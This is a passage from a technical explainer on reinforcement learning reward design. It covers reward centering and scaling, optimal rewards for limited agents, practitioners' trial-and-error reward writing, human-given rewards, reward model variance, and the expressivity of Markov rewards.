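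Adding −8, −4, 0, 4 or 8 to every reward gave five versions of the problem with the same best policy, yet ordinary Q-learning learned at very different rates on them. With centering, the learning curves were nearly the same. The results were similar in a game of catching falling fruit, whether a linear function or a neural network estimated the values.

### A larger test on simulated robots

Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks*, tried the same thing on larger problems. They built 15 continuing tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, and trained four widely used algorithms (DDPG, TD3, SAC and PPO) on each. In some tasks, a robot that falls receives a penalty and returns to a starting position, but the rewards continue, so adding a constant to every reward doesn't change which policy gets the most reward per step.

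Adding 100 to every reward nevertheless made performance worse in 59 of the 60 combinations of task and algorithm, although not every difference was statistically significant. Wan and colleagues subtracted the 100 again before comparing scores, and measured each score from that of an agent acting at random. A change of −100% thus means that the trained agent did no better than chance. These are the changes for two robots, HalfCheetah and Humanoid, which have to run forwards:

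| Algorithm | HalfCheetah, no centering | HalfCheetah, centering | Humanoid, no centering | Humanoid, centering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG | −93% | +2% | −106% | −3% |
| TD3 | −96% | +4% | −132% | −8% |
| SAC | −55% | 0% | −114% | −3% |
| PPO | −70% | +4% | −46% | −2% |

Centering removed almost all of the damage in these tasks. Larger swings remained in a few other tasks, mainly those involving a swimming robot and a humanoid that has to stand up, which none of the algorithms had reliably learned in the first place.

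Centering helped less with high discount factors. Raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 cut the Humanoid scores by between 42% and 75% without centering, and by between 3% and 13% with it. For an ant-like robot that never returns to a starting position, TD3's score fell by 60% without centering and 66% with it. Naik and colleagues saw no such decline on their smaller problems. Wan and colleagues suggest that a higher discount factor makes a hard task harder because the agent has to optimise over a longer period. If so, subtracting the large offset removes only part of the difficulty.

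Centering also improved most results with unshifted rewards. The average gain over the 15 tasks was 9% for PPO, 22% for TD3, 51% for DDPG and 158% for SAC. SAC's average gain comes almost entirely from the swimming robot task, where its score rose more than twentyfold. On the other 14 tasks, its average gain was about 7%. On six Atari games, which Wan and colleagues tested only with unshifted rewards, the algorithm DQN had an average gain of about 11%.

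### Rewards on very different scales

Multiplying the rewards can also destabilize training. If a network learns values by reducing its squared error, making the returns a thousand times larger makes its corrections much larger too, and a step size that worked before may make it diverge. This is one reason a reward tuned for one algorithm can work badly with another.

Scale also affects how much an agent explores. Many algorithms choose actions partly at random but favor better ones, for example by making each action's probability proportional to exp(βA), where A is the action's advantage and β is a fixed setting. With β = 10 and two actions whose advantages differ by 0.1, the agent picks the better one about 73% of the time. Multiplying the rewards by 10 raises this to more than 99.99%, so the agent hardly explores. The best policy is the same in both cases, but an agent that stops exploring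 early may never find it.

An earlier remedy is PopArt, a 2016 method that normalises a value network's targets during training. The network learns normalised values, and the algorithm converts them back by multiplying by the standard deviation of the returns so far and adding their mean. When these statistics change, the same output stands for a different value. Suppose the mean is 0, the standard deviation is 10, and the network outputs 0.5 for some state, which stands for a value of 5. If some very large returns then push the mean to 20 and the standard deviation to 100, the same output would stand for 70. PopArt prevents this by adjusting the network's last layer at the same moment, so that the output becomes −0.15 and still stands for 5.

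DreamerV3, the algorithm that Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, avoids running statistics for its value predictions. It compresses large numbers with a fixed function instead:

symlog(x) = sign(x) ln(|x| + 1)

The logarithmic compression turns 1 into about 0.69, 100 into 4.6 and a million into 13.8, and it treats negative numbers the same way. The algorithm reverses the compression when it reads out a prediction, so the agent still maximises the original rewards. If the agent maximised compressed rewards, its task would change. It would prefer ten rewards of 1, which would count for 6.9 in total, to a single reward of 100, which would count for 4.6.

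Compression causes a problem when the outcome is uncertain. If a state leads to a return of 0 or 100 with equal probability, a network that minimises its squared error on the compressed values learns their average, 2.3. This corresponds to a return of about 9, although the true average is 50. DreamerV3 therefore predicts rewards and returns using a row of reference values, which are close together near zero and far apart further out. The network outputs a probability for each reference value, and its prediction is the average of the values weighted by these probabilities. In training, each observed return is converted into weights on the reference values on either side of it. With reference values at 1 and 10, a return of 4 would put a weight of two-thirds on the 1 and one-third on the 10. The training error depends on the returns only through these weights, so a huge return doesn't produce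 a huge correction.

To keep exploration steady, DreamerV3 also divides returns by the gap between their 5th and 95th percentiles, smoothed over time. Using percentiles prevents a few extreme returns from shrinking the rest. The algorithm never divides by less than 1, because when rewards are rare, almost all returns are near zero, and scaling them up would mostly amplify errors in the network's predictions. DreamerV3 therefore corrects for rewards that are too large but not for ones that are too small. If all rewards were divided by a thousand, the algorithm would give exploration too much weight relative to the returns.

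With one set of settings, DreamerV3 outperformed algorithms tuned for particular domains across more than 150 tasks. It was also the first algorithm to collect diamonds in Minecraft from scratch, without human examples. Hafner and colleagues removed its components one by one on 14 tasks and found that the return scaling and the reference values helped on average, though each mattered only on some tasks. However, DreamerV3's performance depended mostly on the model it learns of its environment.

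In *Reward Scale Robustness for Proximal Policy Optimization via DreamerV3 Tricks*, Sullivan, Huang and colleagues (2023) tested whether the same techniques help PPO, an algorithm without such a model. They trained PPO with the techniques on 57 Atari games, whose highest possible scores range from 10 to 89 million, and on 35 control tasks, whose total reward always lies between 0 and 1,000.

Researchers usually handle the range of Atari scores by clipping each reward to between -1 and 1. When Sullivan and colleagues turned clipping off, ordinary PPO did much worse, and the DreamerV3 techniques recovered most of the loss. With clipping on, the techniques made little difference, and on the control tasks they made PPO slightly worse. The symlog function was the most useful technique. The reference values hurt performance, possibly because one set had to cover every game.

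Clipping did slightly better than the new techniques on Atari even though, unlike them, it changes the task. With clipping, a target worth 1,000 points counts the same as one worth 1, so an agent choosing between one large target and two small ones should go for the small ones. Clipping works on Atari because a policy that collects many rewards usually collects many points. People checked this in these games by looking at the scores, but PPO doesn't guarantee that it holds elsewhere.

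### What the algorithm can correct by itself

For language models, GRPO's advantage formula cancels the effect of rescaling the reward or adding a constant to it. If a verifier gave 10 for a right answer to 17 × 24 and 5 for a wrong one, instead of 1 and 0, the advantages would still be +1.73 and −0.58. The constant is harmless here because each response receives a single reward, however long it is. If the verifier added the constant for every token, longer responses would receive more reward, as wandering did in the table above.

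The size of a difference between rewards sometimes matters, and an algorithm that ignores scale loses that information. Suppose a learned reward model gives one response 0.51 and three others 0.50. GRPO turns these scores into advantages of +1.73 and −0.58, the same as for one right answer and three wrong ones, even if the 0.01 difference is only noise in the reward model. DreamerV3 reduces the risk of this kind of mistake by never dividing by less than 1, but it then treats small rewards as unimportant when they may be the only rewards in the task.

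Offsets are harder to handle in episodic tasks. Naik and colleagues describe an agent that receives −1 on every step until it reaches a goal, so the best policy is the quickest one. Centering would turn every reward into 0 and make all policies equally good. An algorithm can't determine from the rewards alone whether to subtract the −1, because the rewards are the same whether a programmer included it deliberately or by accident. In a continuing task this doesn't matter, because the best policy is the same with or without the offset.

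## Why one goal can be easy or hard to learn depending on its reward

An agent can take thousands of times longer to learn from one reward than from another, even when both have the same best policy. Suppose an agent has to cross 20 rooms, each with two exits, and the wrong exit ends the attempt. If the only reward is 1 for leaving the last room, an agent that chooses at random succeeds about once in a million attempts (2²⁰), and until then every entry in its Q-table stays at zero. If every correct exit gives a reward of 1, an agent that repeats whatever has worked so far rules out one wrong exit with each failure, so it fails at most 20 times.

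Researchers call a reward sparse if it is zero almost everywhere, like the one for leaving the last room, and dense if it gives feedback at most steps. A sparse reward is often easy to write, since it only has to indicate whether the task succeeded. A dense reward is usually easier to learn from, but any number in it could accidentally change the task. Potential-based shaping avoids that risk, though someone still has to guess which states are promising. Most designers use trial and error. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 experienced practitioners for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, and 92% had designed their latest reward this way.

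### The best reward for a limited agent

In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) treated the choice of reward as a search problem. The designer has a measure F, which scores an agent's whole history h in an environment. The agent never sees F. It learns from a reward function r, and the optimal reward is the one whose learner scores best on average over the environments the designer cares about:

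r* = the r that maximises E[F(h)]

The history h includes the agent's clumsy early attempts, so r* depends on the agent's learning algorithm, its settings and how long it has to learn. The definition doesn't require r* to resemble F.

Singh and colleagues tried this on a 6 × 6 grid called Hungry-Thirsty, which has food in one corner, water in another and some walls in between. Eating removes hunger for one step, but only works if the agent is not thirsty. After a drink, thirst returns with probability 0.1 at each step. The designer scores the agent only by the number of steps on which it is not hungry. They ran Q-learning for 75,000 steps with each of 3,240 reward functions based only on hunger and thirst.

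| State | Designer's measure | Best reward found |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry, thirsty | 1 | 1.0 |
| Not hungry, not thirsty | 1 | 0.5 |

The important difference is between the first two rows, because the agent is hungry most of the time. Every reward that beat the best one that ignored thirst gave the agent slightly less when it was thirsty than when it wasn't, and a gap of 0.04 worked best. With much larger gaps, the agent stayed hydrated but ate too rarely. Q-learning can learn without the thirst penalty that drinking leads to eating, but it has to pass that value back across the grid one step at a time, whereas the small penalty provides immediate feedback.

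The agent did very badly when its reward was the designer's measure, 1 for being fed and 0 otherwise. Changing only those two numbers helped a great deal, even though the reward still didn't depend on thirst. Because this task never ends, replacing 0 and 1 with, say, −0.05 and 0.95 doesn't change the best policy. Singh and colleagues suggest that negative rewards help because the Q-table starts near zero. The value of an action that earns a negative reward falls below the values of untried actions, so the agent tries those next. Adding a constant to the reward, which slowed learning in the reward-centering experiments, can therefore speed it up here by making the agent explore.

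In a second experiment, food came in boxes, but the boxes were empty for the first half of the agent's life. The best of about 54,000 rewards was slightly higher for opening a box than for leaving it shut. An agent trained on it spent 10,000 steps opening empty boxes, then began eating as soon as the food appeared.

If the best reward differs from the designer's measure only because the agent is limited, the difference should disappear for an agent without limits. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, tested this with an artificial bird that looks for worms in three dead-end corridors. The bird plans a fixed number of moves ahead, and a worm can be up to eight moves away. They added a bonus for actions that the bird had not taken recently. With no planning, the bonus made no difference, since the bird moved at random whatever its reward was. With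 a planning depth of eight or more, rewarding worms alone was optimal. At depths in between, the bonus helped, in some cases as much as planning two more moves ahead.

In another version, the bird could plan any number of steps ahead, but it could see a worm only when standing on it and couldn't remember where it had looked.

| Agent | Worms eaten per step |
|---|---|
| Moves at random | 0.0060 |
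| Rewarded for worms only | 0.0000086 |
| Rewarded for worms and for actions not taken recently | 0.0745 |
| Remembers where it has looked | 0.1153 |

When the bird was rewarded only for eating worms, which was exactly what its designer wanted, it ate about 1/700 as often as a bird that moved at random. The best reward weighted the novelty bonus nearly seven times as heavily as eating worms. This reward made up for much of the bird's missing memory, but not all of it, so a designer who could give the bird a memory would have done better to do that.

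### Five thousand rewards for one task

A reward that suits one learner may not suit another. Booth and colleagues measured how often this happens, using Hungry-Thirsty with attempts of 200 steps. Each reward function was four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst, in the order of the table above. They chose each number from ±1, ±0.5, ±0.1, ±0.05 and 0, and removed functions that obviously favoured drinking forever, which left 5,196. They trained ten Q-learning agents on each function and ranked the functions by the number of steps without hunger throughout training. A function therefore scored badly if agents learned slowly from it, even if they eventually learned the task. Then they changed one setting, repeated the experiment and compared the two rankings.

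Kendall's τ measures the agreement between two rankings. It is 1 when they are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Ignoring ties, a τ of 0.07 means that the two settings rank a pair of rewards in the same order about 53.5% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance.

| What changed | Reward functions | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|---|
| Discount factor, 0.99 or 0.8 | 5,196 | 0.07 |
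| Discount factor, 0.99 or 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.04 |
| Discount factor, 0.8 or 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.12 |
| Learning rate, 0.25 or 0.05 | 5,196 | 0.11 |
| PPO or A2C | 107 | 0.25 |
| PPO or Q-learning | 107 | 0.13 |
| PPO or DDQN | 107 | −0.04 |
| A2C or Q-learning | 107 | −0.08 |
| A2C or DDQN | 107 | −0.01 |
| DDQN or Q-learning | 107 | −0.06 |

A2C is a policy gradient method, like PPO, and DDQN is a version of Q-learning with a neural network. For these slower algorithms, Booth and colleagues used 107 human-written rewards that were correct in at least the easy layouts of the grid.

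The rows on the discount factor are the hardest to interpret, because changing γ changes the agent's objective as well as how fast it learns. At γ = 0.5, food nine steps away is discounted to about 0.2% of its value. Changing the learning rate doesn't change which policy is best, so the τ of 0.11 for the learning rate is better evidence that the ease of learning from a reward depends on the learner. Some of the disagreement between rankings must also be noise, because each ranking is based on ten runs per reward.

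Booth and colleagues ran the extreme cases another 1,000 times, so noise can't explain them. Q-learning agents trained with the reward [−1, −1, −1, 0.1] stayed fed for between 87,000 and 102,000 steps in total at γ = 0.8, but for only 5,000 to 20,000 at γ = 0.99. This may be because the reward has a large offset. Nearly every step gives a reward of −1, so the typical value in the Q-table is about −5 at γ = 0.8 and heads towards −100 at γ = 0.99. The gap between algorithms could be even larger. With [−0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1], DDQN agents averaged 232,055 steps without hunger over training, and A2C agents averaged 107.

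For both PPO and A2C, the best of the 107 rewards was the designer's own measure, [0, 0, 1, 1]. In each of the other five pairs of algorithms, the best reward was different for each algorithm. This is a problem for research that compares algorithms. If a team tunes its reward while developing a new algorithm and then runs an older one on the same reward, it gives the new one an advantage unrelated to its design.

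### How practitioners write a reward

Booth and colleagues then gave the same task to 30 people with experience in reinforcement learning, mostly doctoral students. Each had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings, with a $10 bonus for an agent in the top ten. Although all the available algorithms could learn from the sparse reward [0, 0, 1, 1], 29 of the 30 people added something to it.

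When food and water were in neighbouring corners, 25 of the 30 final rewards encoded the task, meaning that the best policy under them was the right one. Only 14 did when food and water were in opposite corners, so 53% of the participants submitted a reward that did not encode the task. One of these was [−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1]. Under this reward, an agent that stays beside the water collects 0.5 on most steps. Walking to the food could earn it 1 per step, but only if it arrives without becoming thirsty. On a 4 × 4 grid with the corners adjacent, the walk can be as short as three steps, and the agent arrives able to eat 73% of the time. The longest walk is nine steps, which lowers the chance to 39%, and the best policy is then never to leave the water. The participant who wrote this reward had said during the session that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty was "not the way to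 go".

Most participants (83%) chose their numbers by asking how good each state was. Being fed and not thirsty is best, so it gets 1; being hungry and thirsty is worst, so it gets −1; and the other states get numbers in between. This method doesn't account for how the algorithm adds the numbers up over time. A mildly pleasant state that the agent can stay in forever earns more total reward than an excellent one that it reaches only occasionally. About 30% of the participants mentioned this accumulation at some point.

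Many participants also settled on a worse reward than one they had already tried. Booth and colleagues took the 22 people who had tried several rewards and whose final choice was valid in the easy layouts, and retrained agents on all of their rewards with standard versions of DDQN, PPO and A2C. For 15 of the 22 (68%), at least one discarded reward beat the final one by a wide margin with at least one of the algorithms. One participant had tried [−0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 1], which gave a DDQN agent 138,092 steps without hunger, and then submitted [−5, 15, 5, 100], which gave it 1,031. Booth and colleagues call this overfitting the reward to the algorithm. Participants had an hour to work and training runs were very noisy, so some may just have been misled by an unlucky run.

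### Rewards given by hand

A person can also reward the agent while watching it, instead of using a formula. Knox and Stone found in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* that people who do this tend to give more positive reward than negative. How much harm this bias does depends on the discount factor.

Suppose the owner of the cleaning robot gives it a reward of 1 for every move towards the dock and 0 for any other move, and ends the session when it docks. When the robot is one move away, it can dock and receive a final reward of 1, or it can step back for 0, step forward for 1, and repeat this forever. The second option is worth γ + γ³ + γ⁵ + …, or γ/(1 − γ²).

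| Discount factor | Docking now | Stepping back and forth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 4.74 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 49.7 |

When the discount factor is above about 0.62, the robot earns more discounted reward by looping forever than by docking. Knox and Stone call such loops positive circuits. The bicycle that rode in circles had the same problem because of a faulty reward formula, but here the problem arose because the owner praised good moves and kept quiet about bad ones.

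TAMER, a method Knox and Stone introduced in 2009, avoids the trap by in effect setting γ to 0. It trains a model to predict how much reward the person would give for each action, then takes the action with the highest prediction. The robot goes to its dock because its owner praises moving towards the dock. However, the person has to judge every kind of move. An owner who praised only the docking itself would teach a TAMER robot nothing about how to cross the room, whereas Q-learning could learn that from a single reward at the end.

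Another solution is to change the task. If the robot returns to its starting cell after docking and the session continues, it can earn praise on every move if it keeps docking, but only on every second move if it steps back and forth. In *Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward*, Knox and Stone found that turning a simple episodic task into a continuing one in this way let agents learn well from people's rewards while still taking future rewards into account.

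### Praise as information

These fixes still treat praise as something for the agent to collect, but the people giving it may have meant something else. "Good dog" can be a reward in itself, or it can be a message that the last action was correct. In *People teach with rewards and punishments as communication, not reinforcements*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019) studied which of the two people intend, and concluded strongly in favor of the message.

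Ho and colleagues had participants train a virtual dog on a 3 × 3 grid to follow a path into a house without stepping on a flowerbed. After each move, participants chose a response on a scale from a mild electric shock, through scolding, silence and praise, to a few treats. In the first experiment, they judged every possible move once, each by a different dog. The researchers used these answers to check whether a dog that wanted only treats and praise would ever have gone into the house. Of the 39 participants, 36 had created at least one loop that gave the dog a net positive reward. On average, a dog that walked up the path, back down through the flowerbed and round to the start collected a net reward of 1.2, on a scale where a treat counted as 1 and a shock as −1. One large group of participants rewarded nearly any step that landed on the path, even in the wrong direction.

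People might be expected to notice such loops and close them. In a later experiment, 180 participants trained dogs that actually learned from their feedback. Some of the dogs ran ordinary reinforcement learning algorithms. The others treated each response as evidence about which behaviour the teacher had in mind:

P(π | feedback) ∝ P(feedback | π) × P(π)

Here π is a policy the teacher might want, and in the simplest version all 2,592 possible policies start out equally likely. Suppose the dog has three possible moves, goes right and hears praise. If it assumes that a teacher praises a correct move 90% of the time and a wrong one 10% of the time, the probability that "right" is the correct move rises from 33% to 82%, and to 98% after a second round of praise. These percentages are only for illustration; Ho and colleagues used a smooth curve that also took the strength of the response into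 account. More praise makes the dog more certain, but the dog isn't trying to accumulate praise, so it has no reason to go round again for more.

All the dogs learned to stay on the path, but only those that treated feedback as a message reliably went into the house. The reward maximisers tended to stay outside, walking back and forth for more praise. Their teachers didn't respond by cutting the rewards for steps along the way. If anything, the dogs that could plan ahead received slightly more of these rewards, and their teachers had less success than those teaching dogs that learned by trial and error. The results were similar when the learner on the screen was a preschool child.

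The reward maximisers could learn the task. In simulations, all of the algorithms learned from a teacher who gave a large reward only for entering the house and punished steps backwards or into the flowerbed. The participants, online workers with a few minutes' practice, didn't teach that way. An algorithm built to interpret their feedback did well because its assumption about teachers was roughly true. The same assumption would be wrong for a reward that is meant to be maximised, such as the score in a game.

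### Why an accurate reward model can teach slowly

A reward model scores a language model's responses in place of people. Developers usually judge it by its accuracy, the share of pairs of responses that it ranks in the right order. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that a language model can learn arbitrarily slowly even from a reward model that ranks every pair correctly.

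The reason is visible with only two possible responses. Let p be the probability that the language model gives the better one, and let r₁ and r₂ be the rewards for the better and the worse. The expected reward is pr₁ + (1 − p)r₂. If a single parameter θ sets p through the usual softmax function, the slope that policy gradient follows is

p(1 − p)(r₁ − r₂)

and the variance of the reward, which measures how far apart the rewards of the model's own responses typically are, is p(1 − p)(r₁ − r₂)².

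| Probability of the better response | Difference in reward | Reward variance | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.000025 | 0.0025 |
| 0.001 | 1 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

The reward model is perfectly accurate in all three rows. In the second row, it gives the responses nearly the same reward, and in the third, the language model almost never produces the response worth rewarding. In both cases, the slope of the expected reward is almost flat, so small steps along it improve the reward very slowly.

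Razin and colleagues proved that, for real language models, the time needed to raise the expected reward by a given amount grows at least as fast as 1 over the cube root of the reward's variance. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore makes this minimum time ten times longer. The bound applies to increases in the true reward as well as in the reward model's scores. They also constructed a reward model that ranks almost every pair of responses wrongly but gives one good response a far higher score than the rest. Training with this reward model is still fast, as long as the language model already produces that response occasionally.

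To see whether this matters in practice, researchers trained Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, with seven different rewards. One was a strong existing reward model that stood in for people's true preferences. Five others were ordinary reward models of varying quality, and the last used that first model's scores, squeezed closer together but in the same order. All seven were normalised to the same overall scale.

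| Reward used in training | Variance | Accuracy on the model's own responses |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward models (five) | 0.314 to 0.630 | 59% to 66% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% |
| True reward, squeezed | 0.111 | 100% |

The language model improved much more slowly with the squeezed reward than with the less accurate reward models. For the first couple of passes through the data, training on one of the ordinary reward models even raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward did. That lead doesn't last, because with more training the gains from the ordinary models level off and may reverse as the language model learns to exploit their mistakes. Across the seven rewards, improvement in the true reward after one pass had a correlation of 0.83 with variance, −0.40 with accuracy, and 0.94 with an average of the two. With only seven rewards, one of them built to make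 the point, the exact figures don't mean much, but they suggest that an effective reward needs both variance and accuracy.

Because variance depends on which responses the language model is likely to give, no reward model is best for every language model. Razin and colleagues trained several Pythia and Llama models with four publicly available reward models, and the best reward model differed between language models. The reward model with the lowest score on RewardBench, a standard accuracy test, had the highest variance every time. Training with it produced the largest gains as measured by the reward model itself, but it was so inaccurate that these gains didn't carry over to the true reward.

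### Groups in which every answer scores the same

When a verifier replaces the reward model, the variance of the reward is p(1 − p), where p is the share of the language model's answers that are right. The variance is close to zero for prompts that the model almost never or almost always solves. On these prompts, all the answers in a GRPO group often get the same reward, which makes every advantage zero. With groups of 16, as in the training of R1-Zero, the chance of this is p¹⁶ + (1 − p)¹⁶.

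| Share of right answers | Groups that teach nothing |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 98% |
| 1% | 85% |
| 10% | 19% |
| 50% | 0.003% |
| 90% | 19% |
| 99% | 85% |

The same verifier and problems can give a weak model sparse reward and a stronger model dense reward, because the stronger model solves more of the problems. A developer can change how often a model earns reward without changing how the reward is calculated, by choosing problems of middling difficulty or by training the model on worked solutions first.

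GRPO corrects part of the problem that Razin and colleagues describe, because dividing by the standard deviation magnifies small differences between rewards. It also magnifies accidental differences, and it can't help if the rewards are exactly equal. Razin and colleagues ran their main experiments with RLOO, an algorithm that subtracts a baseline but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, though they report that their conclusions also hold in tests with GRPO.

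### Scoring a reward before training on it

Trial and error is slow partly because each trial means training an agent. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, proposed a way to check a reward function beforehand. Someone who knows the task ranks a few examples of behaviour. The reward function also ranks them, by their returns. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient is the agreement between the two rankings, measured with the same Kendall's τ that Booth and colleagues used:

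(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs on which the rankings agree, Q is the number on which they disagree, and X and Y are the numbers of pairs tied in only one ranking.

A reward for a self-driving car might give a return of 10 for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A driving style that crashes one time in ten has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so this reward ranks it above staying parked, which most people would not do. The other five of the six comparisons among these four options come out right, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. To get the sixth right, the designer would have to set the return for a crash below −90. No single number in the reward looks wrong, so it helps to compare whole trips.

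Muslimani and colleagues tested this by asking 11 practitioners to pick the better of two reward functions for Hungry-Thirsty. When they saw only the functions, they picked the one that trained better agents 65% of the time. When they also saw the coefficient, they did so 93% of the time and found the work less demanding. One participant complained that without the coefficient they had to "just look at the reward function and guess what will happen".

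Choosing between two finished rewards is easier than writing one. For *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked another 11 practitioners to set the eight weights of a reward for Lunar Lander, a game in which a spacecraft must land between two flags. Agents trained on the final rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time if the designer had seen the coefficient, and 20% if not. The groups had only six and five members, and the spread in the smaller one is consistent with one person's reward working perfectly and the other four failing completely. Even with the coefficient, participants changed their weights 44 times on average.

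The coefficient measures whether a reward describes the goal, not how fast an agent will learn from it. When there are no ties, it equals twice the accuracy minus 1, so the squeezed reward in Razin and colleagues' experiment would get a perfect score. It also does not change when the reward is rescaled or, for behaviours that start from the same state, when potential-based shaping is added. This is right for a test of whether a reward describes the goal, but either change can determine whether an agent learns quickly or not at all.

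### Leaving the search to a program

Singh and colleagues searched for rewards over a grid of numbers, but a search can also cover reward functions written as code. Eureka, a system that Ma and colleagues presented in 2023, had the language model GPT-4 read an environment's source code and a description of the task, then write several reward functions. It trained agents on each one, gave the results to GPT-4 and asked for improvements. Its rewards beat those written by human experts on 83% of 29 simulated tasks. To compare candidates, Eureka needed a separate measure of success for each task, which plays the same role as F in the definition of an optimal reward. Training agents on every candidate also takes time, and Muslimani, Du and colleagues left such tools out of their Lunar Lander study because participants would have had to wait too long for each result.

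Their own way to automate the work is to learn the reward from a person's comparisons. The coefficient itself is no use for this, since it counts agreements and so jumps from one value to another, which gives a neural network no slope to follow. They replaced the count with a smooth function, the average over all compared pairs of

y × tanh(α(G₁ − G₂))

where G₁ and G₂ are the returns that the learned reward gives to the two behaviours, and y is 1 if the person preferred the first and −1 if they preferred the second. With a large α, each term is close to 1 when the reward agrees with the person and close to −1 when it doesn't. With a moderate α, the score also rises as the returns move apart, so training favours rewards that separate good behaviour from bad as well as ranking it correctly. In Lunar Lander and two simulated robot tasks, agents trained on these rewards did as well as or better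 than agents trained on rewards learned with the standard method. In the racing game Gran Turismo 7, they picked up more clearly distinct driving styles.

The result still depends on what the designer supplies. For the Lunar Lander study, one team member watched 148 pairs of video clips and chose the better landing in each. The team had also supplied eight features, such as the lander's speed, and assumed that some weighting of them could describe a good landing. If the clips had shown only gentle approaches, a reward could have matched every choice and still been badly wrong for crashes.

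## Goals a reward cannot express and goals it does not reveal

The Lunar Lander study assumed that some reward function describes a good landing and that a person's choices between video clips would reveal it. Either assumption can fail, and a better learning algorithm doesn't help when it does. Some goals have no reward function of the usual kind. Others have one, but everything the agent observes fits a very different reward function equally well.

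### A task that no ordinary reward describes

In 2004 the computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, which holds that whatever people mean by a goal or purpose amounts to maximising the expected sum of a numerical reward the agent receives. If so, a designer who knows the goal only has to find the right reward.

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) examines which tasks a reward can express in environments with finitely many states and actions. It considers only Markov rewards, which can depend on the current state, the action and the next state, but not on anything earlier. The cleaning robot's reward is Markov, and standard algorithms such as Q-learning assume Markov rewards. The paper defines a task as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions.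 For each of these three types, it identifies tasks that no Markov reward can express.

Abel, Precup and colleagues (2021), in a DeepMind post also called *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, give the example of going all the way round a grid, either clockwise or counterclockwise. The cleaning robot's six cells form a ring, so its owner could set it the same task: keep circling the floor in either direction, and never turn back. (The dock no longer ends the attempt.)

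The obvious reward is 1 for each move along the ring. With γ = 0.9, forever circling in either direction returns 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, but so does moving back and forth between two neighbouring cells.

No other Markov reward does better. Suppose that one did, so that both ways of circling had a higher return than every other policy.

1. If the counterclockwise policy were not optimal, a different move in some cell would improve it. The robot passes through every cell, so changing that one move would raise its return from the start. But the changed policy still goes counterclockwise in the other five cells, so it is neither of the two acceptable policies, and it beats one of them. The counterclockwise policy must therefore be optimal, and so must the clockwise one.
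2. Each of these policies visits every cell, so in every cell both the clockwise and the counterclockwise move must be optimal. A robot that always makes one of these two moves is then optimal too, however it mixes them. Shuttling between two cells ties with circling, which contradicts the assumption.

Whether a clockwise move is right depends on which way the robot was already going, and a Markov reward cannot take that into account.

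A reward can express the goal of following a single acceptable policy if the agent visits every state. The designer can give 1 for the move that the policy makes in each state and 0 for all others. A reward can fail to express the goal when the designer would accept either of two policies but not a mixture of them.

Abel and colleagues also estimated how common such tasks are. For each setting they tested, they drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies in a small environment, usually one with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, Markov rewards could express some of the sets but not all, and they could express fewer when the acceptable policies differed more. Designers don't choose their goals at random, though, so these results are weak evidence of how often designers run into the problem.

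A designer can check whether a suitable reward exists for a task. A policy's return is a weighted sum of rewards, so requiring one policy to beat another gives a linear inequality in the unknown rewards. Abel and colleagues' algorithm sets up these inequalities for the acceptable policies and for those that differ from one of them in a single state. A standard solver then either finds suitable rewards or shows that none exist. This takes polynomial time, but the designer has to know the environment exactly. Abel and colleagues also proved that a task can have a suitable reward in each of two environments even though no single reward works in both.

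In a later review, *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) informally restate the result as a claim that every finite environment has a set of acceptable policies that no reward can express. This is too strong, because in an environment with one state, a reward of 1 for each acceptable action and 0 for the rest expresses any set. The original theorem is only that inexpressible sets exist in some environments.

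### The axioms behind the reward hypothesis

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly which goals satisfy the hypothesis. They describe a goal as a set of preferences between histories, where a history is everything the agent has observed and done. As outcomes can be uncertain, the preferences also cover lotteries, which produce different histories with given probabilities. Four of their axioms come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice:

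- **Completeness.** Of any two lotteries, the designer prefers one or is indifferent.
- **Transitivity.** A designer who likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, likes A at least as much as C.
- **Independence.** A designer who prefers A to B also prefers a coin flip between A and C to the same coin flip between B and C.
- **Continuity.** If B ranks between A and C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.

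If preferences satisfy these axioms, there is a utility function u that assigns a number to each history so that the designer always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The designer can turn u into a reward by giving the agent the change in utility at each step, since these changes add up to the utility of the whole history. However, this reward may depend on everything that has happened so far.

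A Markov reward needs a fifth axiom, which Bowling and colleagues call temporal γ-indifference. Let t be one step of experience and let A and B be two possible continuations. In terms of utility, the axiom requires that

u(t, then A) − u(t, then B) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)]

where γ(t) is between 0 and 1 and depends only on t. Putting the same step in front of both continuations may shrink the difference between them, but may not reverse it. Bowling and colleagues proved that preferences satisfy all five axioms exactly when a Markov reward r and a discount factor γ(t) exist such that

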